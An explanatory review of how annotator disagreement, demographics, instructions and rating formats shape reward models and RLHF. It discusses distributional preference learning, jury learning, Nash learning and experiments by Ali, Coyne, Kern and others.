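Reward models also apply what they learn from one prompt to others, so they cannot set each answer's reward independently. According to a theorem from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), summarised in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), standard fitting can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. A real reward model learns its features during training, which should make such extreme failures less likely. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing what fitting tends towards, not as predicting each answer's reward.

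### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, described in the simplest version by a mean and a standard deviation. To predict whether answer A will be preferred to answer B, the model calculates the probability that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's. Answers that annotators disagree about should get wide distributions. A developer can then read those answers to find out why annotators disagree, or choose cautiously by comparing the low ends of the distributions. For example, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has its bottom 1% below about −2.7, while an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has its bottom 1% below about −0.2. The cautious choice is the second answer,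 despite its lower mean.

They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which record the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. At first the prompts indicated which standard applied, because the harmlessness prompts mostly tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested the reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model that compared the low ends of the answers' score distributions did so in 13.4%. On ordinary prompts, it identified the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

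The improvement came from the caution, since the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer in 32.1% of pairs when it compared mean scores. The researchers also created the conflict themselves, and they tested the reward models without training a chatbot on them. Caution is appropriate when disagreement is a sign of danger, but it would probably make the college chatbot worse, because customers disagree about information on the Pell Grant and a cautious reward would penalize that information.

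A wide range is also ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from indifference hidden by a forced choice. Annotators who split 50–50 may belong to two groups with different preferences, or they may all think the answers equally good and pick one because the form doesn't allow a tie. Adding a tie option would help distinguish these cases.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for toxic comments that keeps track of which annotators disagree. A model is trained to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings into a verdict. It can also find the smallest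 change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to specify juries for judging whether comments were toxic. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05. The experiment shows that the choice of jury affects judgments of toxicity, but it did not involve training a chatbot.

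To use a jury, a developer has to record who made each judgement, collect personal information about annotators and get enough ratings from each of them to predict their next rating. A jury can only include the kinds of people who labelled the data. Somebody also has to decide who sits on the jury, whereas the mix of people was previously a by-product of hiring.

Another option is to fit a separate reward model to each group. In the sleep example, one model would favour A and the other B, so each user could get the answer that suits them. This works best for matters of taste that affect only the person asking. But splitting the data leaves fewer comparisons for each model, and in a team as small as OpenAI's some groups would contain a single annotator. If the developer doesn't know an annotator's group, it has to infer it from the annotator's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion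 of AI Alignment*, point out that this is hopeless when each person contributes only one comparison.

Separate rewards also postpone the problem of combining preferences. A chatbot needs one policy on whether to help with a dangerous request, so the developer still has to weigh the groups against each other. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) criticizes methods that represent several groups for this reason, arguing that they change who votes without fixing the faults of the voting rule.

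### Why no voting rule is neutral

Another option is to change the rule. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and trains a model whose answers would win or tie a vote against any other model's. In the sleep example it would choose A, which beats both alternatives by 60 to 40, and it would still choose A if C were removed. The 40% who rank A last would then always get their least favourite answer.

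Gölz and colleagues compared the methods by the average benefit to users. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to a user, and that users choose more reliably when the difference in value is larger. If users pick the better answer 99.3% of the time when the difference is at its maximum, and each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average benefit. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, while RLHF can do far worse when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, as it does in practice. These are worst-case results and give little indication of the loss on an ordinary dataset.

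A developer who wants the highest average benefit therefore has a reason to prefer Nash learning, while one who wants an answer that few people dislike has a reason to keep the Borda count. Averaging people's own ratings would give weight to the poorer students' need for information about grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, can show which properties each rule has, but choosing among those properties is a value judgement.

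Majority rule can't always settle these disagreements, because majorities can contradict one another. Suppose a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle like this to show that the rewards RLHF learns depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. Nash learning would pick each answer a third of the time, which is fair in one sense but gives different users different answers at random.

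How a developer stores its data can rule out some ways of combining annotators' preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that knowing the share of annotators who prefer one answer to the other, for every pair, is enough to compute the Borda count or to count majority victories. It isn't enough for a rule that counts first choices, because two groups with different first choices can produce the same shares.

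### Three roles for annotators

Whether any of these compromises is biased depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Under *extension*, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to judge, and the developer can overrule them whenever they differ. Under *evidence*, they know something the developer doesn't, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, their choice counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which must be representative of the public, and the developer must agree to be bound by it.

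| Role | Whom to select | How to check their work | How to combine their judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Compare it with the developer's own labels, or measure agreement | One verdict per item, treating disagreement as error |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Measure agreement | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Avoid both agreement and the developer's labels as tests | Keep the proportions |
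| Authority | A random, representative sample | Avoid both agreement and the developer's labels as tests | By a rule that is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

In the sleep example, screening could raise the share of annotators who like brevity from 60% to 70% and make A the winner. If the annotators are an extension of the developer, this is good quality control, provided the developer wants brief answers. If they are evidence of what the public likes, it is sampling bias, because the data would overstate the demand for brevity. If they have the authority to decide the outcome, screening deprives people of a vote and would be wrong even if A would have won without it.

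The same applies to combining judgements. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A wins and the 40% vanish from the data. This is reasonable if the 40% misapplied the developer's standard. It is a distortion if they were meant to show what people want. (Experiments have measured the effect of majority voting on real data, and a later section describes them.)

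Coyne concludes that worries about an unrepresentative pool of annotators are "simply misplaced" when the annotators' role is extension. InstructGPT is the main example, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The conclusion is correct, but it does not show that extension was the right role to choose. Coyne accepts that extension risks elitism and paternalism, because it leaves decisions that affect everyone to a few people. Extension also has the advantage of keeping responsibility with the developer.

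For that reason, Coyne is especially critical of developers who say their annotators have one role but treat them as if they had another. A company that presents its annotators as representatives of the public, but removes those who disagree with its researchers, appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control of it. Leaving the role unclear is also a fault. OpenAI told annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree, though nobody has tested this by changing only the role described in the instructions.

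Some mixtures of roles make sense. For example, a developer can adopt a community's view of what is offensive as its own standard, and then look for annotators who know that community. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, and Coyne counts this as a minor inconsistency with extension. But this seems to be one of the mixtures that make sense, if OpenAI's researchers wanted to recognise such speech across many groups.

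Coyne recommends dividing annotation by subject and assigning each part its own role. A developer could settle the chatbot's tone by extension, since tone depends largely on what product it wants to sell. It would need evidence from knowledgeable people about the correct dose of a medicine, and evidence of what a community thinks about offensive language. A representative panel would have the authority to decide whether the chatbot should take a position on a disputed election. Separate processes cost more to run, and their results can conflict, for instance when a panel wants the chatbot to answer a question that the developer wants it to refuse. Someone then has to decide how much each result counts, and Coyne notes that this decision too could rest on extension, evidence or authority.

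## Experiments that change who gives the feedback

A direct way to test whether hiring different annotators would produce a different model is to train copies of the same model on different people's feedback and compare the results. OpenAI's held-out annotators could not provide this test, because they only judged a model that other people's feedback had already shaped. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test for gender, politics and ethnicity. They also varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training algorithm.

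### How 1,095 people rated a chatbot's answers

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different answers, with about three people rating each answer.

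The researchers used keywords to select prompts about gender from collections of hostile and biased prompts, then had a 7-billion-parameter model without safety training answer them. For some answers, they told the model to write as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy. One prompt asked in crude terms why women are such a nuisance, and the model replied that women are a blessing, caring and nurturing. Annotators might disagree about whether that reply is kind or patronising. Among the answers they rated as emotionally aware, annotators rated 33.5% as stereotyped and 20.8% as toxic.

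Annotators gave the same answer different ratings in 85.3% of cases. The disagreement is smaller than this figure suggests, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings, and three people choosing at random among five options would differ 96% of the time.

Ali and colleagues then estimated how ratings varied with each characteristic while holding the others constant. They report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure refers to odds (the probability of a rating divided by the probability of not giving it). If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, the estimate implies that about 35% of men would. The other differences convert in the same way:

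| Annotators | Compared with | Dimension | Odds ratio | If 40% of the comparison group agreed |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black annotators | White annotators | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 49% |
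| Black annotators | White annotators | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 51% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 28% |

(The paper's abstract gives 27.9% as the political difference in emotional awareness, but that is the figure for sensitivity.)

The analysis covered 14 characteristics on five dimensions, and these seven differences were the significant ones among the 70 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear by chance. A strict correction for 70 comparisons would clearly keep three of the seven: Black annotators' higher ratings for sensitivity, men's lower ratings for stereotyping, and the lower helpfulness ratings from people in their fifties. Black annotators' ratings for emotional awareness are borderline, while the gender difference in toxicity and both political differences would no longer be significant. Such a correction can discard real effects, but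 the weaker results include two of the three differences that the researchers later tested by training models.

### Training on one group at a time

For that test, they used DPO to fine-tune copies of seven "uncensored" open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The copies were trained on the ratings of women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black annotators, with the higher-rated answer treated as the preferred one. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label emotional awareness in the trained models' answers as present or absent and to score toxicity from 0 to 1.

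Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black annotators' ratings was also about 5 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by about 0.035. Each difference appeared only on the dimension the models had been trained for, so training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not change emotional awareness.

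Black and conservative annotators saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than White and liberal annotators did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Perhaps generous ratings give a model less information about what to improve. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to those of White and liberal annotators, in which case a different judge might have reversed the ranking.

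The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may itself be demographically biased. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of human groups. Pooled over the three tasks, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. The paper did not test GPT-4o-mini, but it cites an earlier study of two commercial models that found the poorest match with Black annotators.

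Ali and colleagues had two human experts grade 50 answers, and the experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, so its grades were not arbitrary. But disagreement on 15% of answers is large compared with a difference of 5 points. Random grading errors would affect both models equally and largely cancel out, but a bias toward the answers one group preferred could favor one model. Having members of each group judge the trained models would have shown whether Black annotators preferred the model trained on Black annotators' ratings.

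The groups were also small. Only 138 participants were Black, and at five answers each they gave 690 ratings per dimension. If those ratings were spread at random over the 1,761 answers, and the White sample was the same size, about two-thirds of the answers rated by one group had no rating from the other. Some of the gap could therefore come from the groups rating different answers. The result held across seven models, but all seven learned from the same ratings, so averaging over them cannot remove this problem. Training two models on random halves of one group's ratings would show how large a gap arises by chance.

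Agreement within each group was low, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black annotators, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Each model therefore learned an average of judgments from people who often disagreed. If gender were the main reason people disagreed about toxicity, women should have agreed with one another much more than they did.

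The choice of prompts probably enlarged the differences, since one would expect annotators' gender and politics to affect how they judge answers about women and men, some of them written from a patriarchal point of view. Keeping to one subject made the comparison cleaner, but the result might not carry over to requests for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. The uncensored models also started out more toxic than a commercial chatbot would, which left more room for improvement. The experiment makes it plausible that changing the annotators can shift a small model's scores by a few points on a contested subject. Emotional awareness was scored only by GPT-4o-mini, so the experiment does not establish that White or liberal annotators produce a more emotionally aware model by any other standard.

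### What happens to the ratings afterwards

Decisions about processing the ratings had larger effects than the choice of group. In one experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on the toxicity ratings from all participants and combined them in five ways:

| Treatment of the ratings | Ratings left for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest point | 1,761 | 0.229 |
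| Take the most common rating, breaking ties at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Take one annotator's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | about 260 | 0.039 |

(The researchers' definitions imply the numbers of ratings, and the last one is an estimate from the overall rate of disagreement.)

They conclude that disagreement among raters is informative, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also left three times as much training data, and they report no comparison with datasets of equal size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging left one rating per answer, as majority voting did, and still achieved 95% of the full reduction. Dataset size may well explain the poor result for unanimous answers, which made up only about 15% of the data.

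Majority voting was also at a disadvantage here because three annotators choosing among five ratings often don't produce a majority. If the ratings are 2, 3 and 5, for example, the rule picks one at random, which amounts to asking a single annotator. This is probably why majority voting did hardly better than using one annotator's rating. With ten annotators per answer or only two options, it might have done much better.

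The success of averaging also weakens the claim that keeping disagreement protects minority views. An average of 3 could come from three people who all chose "neutral" or from three people who chose 1, 3 and 5, and the average doesn't preserve the difference. Even when every rating stays in the data, training combines them into one compromise, which for ordinary reward models tends towards the Borda count. The experiment measured how much toxicity fell but did not test whether any minority preferred the result. It supports a narrower, practical conclusion that developers who have paid for three ratings of each answer should use all three.

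The rating scale mattered less. The full five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a two-point version by 0.198. All annotators used the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings afterwards. They made the two-point version by dropping every "neutral" rating, so it also had less data. The experiment therefore shows what is lost by simplifying ratings after collecting them, but people given only two options might answer differently.

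The last experiment compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from those that score above their average. When models were trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. This comparison is hard to interpret because GRPO needs a score for every new answer, and no annotator had rated the new answers. The paper defines the score by converting human ratings, from 1 if annotators strongly disagree that an answer is toxic to 0 if they strongly agree. The gap may therefore reflect this set-up more than a general weakness of GRPO.

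Training with DPO on one dimension also improved another. Models trained only to be less toxic became more emotionally aware by 0.068, almost as much as models trained for emotional awareness (0.083). Models trained only for emotional awareness became less toxic by about 0.146. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing uncensored models milder answers, regardless of which question the annotators were asked. This explanation fits poorly with the finding that differences between groups stayed within one dimension, though a general shift would be easier to detect than a gap of a few points.

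### Which groups differ depends on the question

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked annotators about fairness in content moderation. They paired online comments, often toxic, that mentioned a group such as Catholics with automatically written versions that mentioned another group. Annotators judged whether deleting only one comment in a pair would be unfair, and predicted how the average American would answer. The 1,000 annotators each judged 20 pairs, drawn from the 1,500 on which earlier annotators had disagreed most.

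Gender made no difference to annotators' own opinions, and the effect of race was small and not significant. Education mattered more. The odds of accepting unequal treatment of the two comments were 0.79 times as high for annotators whose education ended with high school as for graduates. If 30% of graduates accepted it, about 25% of the high-school group would. People aged 38 and over were also less likely than younger people to accept it, with an odds ratio of 0.85. (The paper's discussion reverses the age difference, but its definitions and results imply this direction.) Independents were less willing to accept unequal treatment than Democrats, while Republicans did not differ significantly from Democrats. These results hold after a correction for multiple comparisons.

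The annotators' predictions about the average American depended on more of their characteristics than their personal opinions did. White annotators were more likely than others to expect the average American to want equal treatment, and LGBTQ+ annotators were less likely than others to expect it. This matters for the role that Coyne calls evidence about a community's views, because it suggests that asking unrepresentative annotators what the public thinks, instead of what they think themselves, may not solve the problem.

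Lerner and colleagues also trained classifiers on each group's answers. The classifiers behaved differently, but a classifier trained on a group's own data was not usually the best at predicting that group's judgements. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever group's data the classifier was trained on. For people in two groups, combining the groups' classifiers with equal weight predicted judgements better than training one classifier on all the answers. So the groups differed on average, but a group's answers were of limited help in predicting what its members would say about a particular pair.

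### When groups hardly differ

Some evidence conflicts with this. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 550 people short dilemmas and asked which of two actions was better. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs wonders whether to admit the fear to an equally frightened team. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas, and the researchers counted how often they chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled action.

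The groups' averages were very close. Men chose the empathetic action 43% of the time and women 41%. The figure was 42% for Americans, for people from England and for everyone else. Men and women both chose the assertive action 49% of the time. The largest gap among sizeable groups was between people aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54, who chose it 41% of the time.

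Taubenfeld and colleagues' results conflict with Ali and colleagues' less than they first appear to. Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between Germans and Americans on any dimension, and none between men and women on emotional awareness, sensitivity or helpfulness. Their clearest differences were by ethnicity. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not analyse ethnicity or politics, and because their raters were mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, they could not detect differences between more distant cultures.

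Averages over hundreds of dilemmas can also hide disagreement about particular ones. Suppose men recommend the empathetic action in disputes between friends and women recommend it in disputes at work. Both groups could choose it 42% of the time and still disagree about most dilemmas. Comparing the groups dilemma by dilemma would show whether this happens, although with ten raters per dilemma, many dilemmas would have only a few raters from each group.

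Several earlier studies found that demographics explain little about individuals. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) cites work showing that individual annotators often differ more than demographic groups do, and a study in which the difficulty of a text and the annotator's general sensitivity explained more of the variation than demographics did. Occhipinti and colleagues add that an annotator's own past judgements or stated values predict new judgements better than demographic labels do. Assuming that a user is typical of a group will therefore often be wrong, and a developer that wants to know what one user prefers should look at that user's choices.

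Even small group differences can greatly affect a model trained on everyone's choices, because a preference shared within a group does not average out. Suppose that 53% of one group and 47% of another prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one. Knowing a person's group barely helps predict their choice. But with β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the ideal RLHF solution would give the cautious answer 77% of the time if the developer hired only from the first group, and 23% if it hired only from the second. Ali and colleagues' models, however, differed by only a few points.

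Group membership matters most where a group's judgements lean consistently in one direction and the overall vote is close. Offensiveness may be such a case. In the ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 points more offensive than the average annotator did on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of a step on the original five-point scale. Women differed from the average by only 0.003. Changing the demographic mix should have little effect on questions where nearly everyone agrees, or where people differ for reasons unrelated to their group.

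### When the answers are all alike

To separate group differences from individual ones, researchers need data that links each judgement to the person who made it. In 2024, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset of feedback on language models that they describe as participatory, representative and individualised. Individualised records let researchers compare a person's choices with those of others in the same group and with that person's earlier choices.

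A varied group of annotators is of little use, however, if all the answers they see are alike. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries. According to Ali and colleagues' account of that work, the models' preferences varied much less than the people's, which limits what annotators can express by choosing among the models' answers. For example, if every answer advises a worried employee to talk to the manager, an annotator who would rather keep quiet can't express that preference.

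Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and questions. They put their dilemmas to 25 models, told each to commit to one action and sampled 20 answers per dilemma. Even when people were split almost evenly, a model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time on average. Taking one answer from each of ten models from different families added little variety, since they still agreed at least 83% of the time. To fix this, a developer has to give people more varied answers to compare, as well as hire different people. Zhang and colleagues propose ways of sampling such answers.

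### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Recruiting people from many groups is expensive, so some researchers instead tell a language model to judge text as a member of a group would, such as a Black woman with a college degree. Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether such a profile makes a model's ratings more like those of the real group. They used 7,210 tweets, Reddit comments and work emails, which 971 people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness.

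The researchers compared the full spread of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. Four men rated one angry comment about abortion laws 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the women disagreed more. The researchers calculated how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's predicted ratings into the group's, then converted the result into a similarity score from 0 to 1. With a male profile, Llama 70B put most of its probability on the second and third points and scored 0.91. With a female profile, it put 84% on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67, because two of the four women had rated the comment 3 or 5.

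The profiles improved 10 of 11 pretrained models. Among 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind that people use as judges, they improved five, made no difference to two and made five worse. The effect also varied by group. Telling an instruction-tuned model to rate offensiveness like a White person or a man did not do the harm that other profiles did. Compared with giving no profile, telling it to judge as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074 on average, and by 0.087 for Black women.

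Much of this happened because the profiles exaggerated group differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, yet the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings. The models' politeness ratings still moved closer to those of some groups, because the models had been rating emails as much less polite than people did and almost any increase reduced the gap. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the same direction as the group's actual difference from the average.

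Larger models matched human ratings better overall but gained no more from the profiles. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so bigger commercial models might do better. An average of six people rated each text across all groups, so each group had few raters per text. Still, the decline in how well the models represented Black annotators' views on offensiveness is large compared with the other effects, and the researchers warn against using demographic prompts instead of recruiting people.

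More detailed profiles don't solve the problem. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested every combination of the available characteristics on five tasks with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three characteristics. Mistral's agreement with people rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Including all eight characteristics was never the best choice. On politeness, four models did best with no profile, and adding the annotator's race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

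Even the gains may be partly due to chance. Eight characteristics can form 255 combinations, and the best of 255 noisy results will usually look better than a single baseline. A developer would have to choose the combination before seeing the human ratings, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that the characteristics that most influenced people's ratings did not reliably help the models.

A model can also choose a label that none of a text's human annotators chose. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) counted how often four models did this, and found that the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones in these cases. Three of the four datasets had only about six annotators per text, so a seventh person might have agreed with the model. But the result is still a reason not to use a model's confidence to decide when to trust it in place of people.

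A developer needs ratings from real members of a group, on the same kind of text, to find out whether a profile works for that group. Occhipinti and colleagues could detect the models' exaggeration only because Black annotators had already rated the comments. A developer with such ratings can train on them directly or, as in jury learning, use them to predict how the same people would judge new cases.

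## Experiments that change what annotators are told and how they answer

Even when a developer recruits the right people, their answers depend on what the developer asks and on the form they fill in. Researchers can measure this by giving similar annotators the same texts and changing only the instructions or the form. Most of these experiments used classifiers or older question-answering models, so they provide more evidence about labels than about chatbots.

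### The same texts with different instructions

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked crowdworkers who already knew a film reviewer's verdict to mark the words in the review that supported it. They wrote seven versions of the instructions. Four were vague and asked for the "words" or "parts" that "support" the verdict or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more added four worked examples to a vague instruction, one with single words marked and the other with whole phrases. The seventh told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the verdict. Three workers marked each of 100 reviews under each version.

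Workers marked 21% of the words when they applied the removal test and 45% when the examples showed whole phrases. With vague instructions, they marked 29% to 38%. Asking for "parts" instead of "words" made no consistent difference. Workers also agreed with each other most under the removal test, while examples did not improve agreement. On 100 commonsense questions, workers again marked the fewest words under the removal test, but most of the agreement results did not recur.

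Chiang and Lee used these annotations to score five explanation methods, algorithms that estimate which words a classifier relied on. They did not train a model on them. One method, Integrated Gradients, matched the workers best under two versions of the instructions and came third under the other five. The differences were modest, and the researchers report no second run of any version to show how much the scores vary by chance. But a reader who saw only one ranking could not tell that it depended on a sentence in the instructions.

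Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, kept the definitions fixed too and changed only the layout of the task. They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five layouts. Each layout asked whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language, and three people judged each of 3,000 tweets in every layout:

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
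|---|---:|---:|
| Both questions on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It also requires the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice. The gap between 26.8% and 33.5% corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.38. Ali and colleagues found an odds ratio of about 1.22 between women and men judging toxicity. The tasks differ, but screen layout can evidently affect labels as much as the choice of annotators does.

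Kern and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on the labels from each layout. They tested the classifiers on labels from all five layouts and measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on flagged and unflagged tweets). The classifier trained on single-screen labels was the worst at detecting offensive language, scoring 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, it scored in the middle of the range.

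No classifier did best on test labels from the layout it was trained on, as it should have if it had learned patterns specific to that layout. The layout therefore had a clearer effect on how many tweets people flagged than on the standard each classifier learned. We also can't tell which layout was right. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators were tired by the second batch of questions, but the higher rates in the first batch could equally come from people looking harder for the one thing they had been asked to find.

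### Copying the examples, and changing the scale

Worked examples matter more when annotators write text than when they label it. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language understanding. The instructions for each dataset included sample questions. On average, 73% of a dataset's samples shared one phrasing, which also appeared in about 61% of the questions the workers wrote. In one set of questions about event duration, all three samples used "How long", as did 88% of the workers' questions.

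Some of this overlap would happen anyway, since "What is" is a common way to start a question in English. To check for copying, Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing annotators any samples, and the dominant phrasing became much rarer.

They also trained models on the data. In DROP, the test of reasoning over a paragraph, the dominant phrasings included "How many yards" and "How many field goals". A model trained only on such questions scored 75.7 on others like them and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the rest were not harder. About 62% of DROP's test questions also use the dominant phrasings, so the usual test would have hidden most of the first model's weakness.

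With full training data, the problem was smaller. Averaged over seven datasets, the smaller models scored 56.4 on questions with the dominant phrasing and 52.4 on the others. Larger models, tested on six of the datasets, scored 54.8 and 53.4. Current models are far larger and may depend less on phrasing, but annotators who write demonstrations for a chatbot could still copy the examples they are shown. If a developer's sample answers all end with a bulleted list, annotators will probably write more answers that do, and judges trained on the same samples are unlikely to object.

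The format of the judgement can also reverse a preference. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared rating each chatbot answer from 1 to 7 with choosing the better of two. Preferences inferred from the ratings disagreed with the direct choices about 60% of the time, both for people and for a language model acting as the annotator. Random choices between two answers would disagree only half the time, so many of these cases must be ties in one format but not in the other. People gave higher ratings to answers packed with information, but put more weight on accuracy when they compared two answers directly.

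Bansal and colleagues fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the choices, then used each to select answers from the same language model. Judges who made direct comparisons preferred the system built on comparisons, but judges who gave ratings did not. A developer who uses one format for both training and testing would therefore miss the effect of the format. Ali and colleagues could not detect such an effect when they compared rating scales, because they converted finished ratings.

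### Annotators with no settled preference

An annotator whose answer changes with the layout or scale may not have had a firm view. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before debating how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making to distinguish several things an answer can represent.

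A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to respond. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One annotator rated the same neutral reply to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

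Annotators may also interpret the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. They can then disagree about an answer even if they want the same things from a chatbot. Asking each of them twice won't reveal this if they each apply their own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, and replacing broad questions with narrower ones about accuracy, completeness or clarity.

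These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A developer should discard or give less weight to non-attitudes, and should improve the question when preferences are constructed or annotators read the question differently. Methods that preserve disagreement, such as distributional preference learning, are appropriate only when people really want different things, because applying them to non-attitudes would preserve noise.

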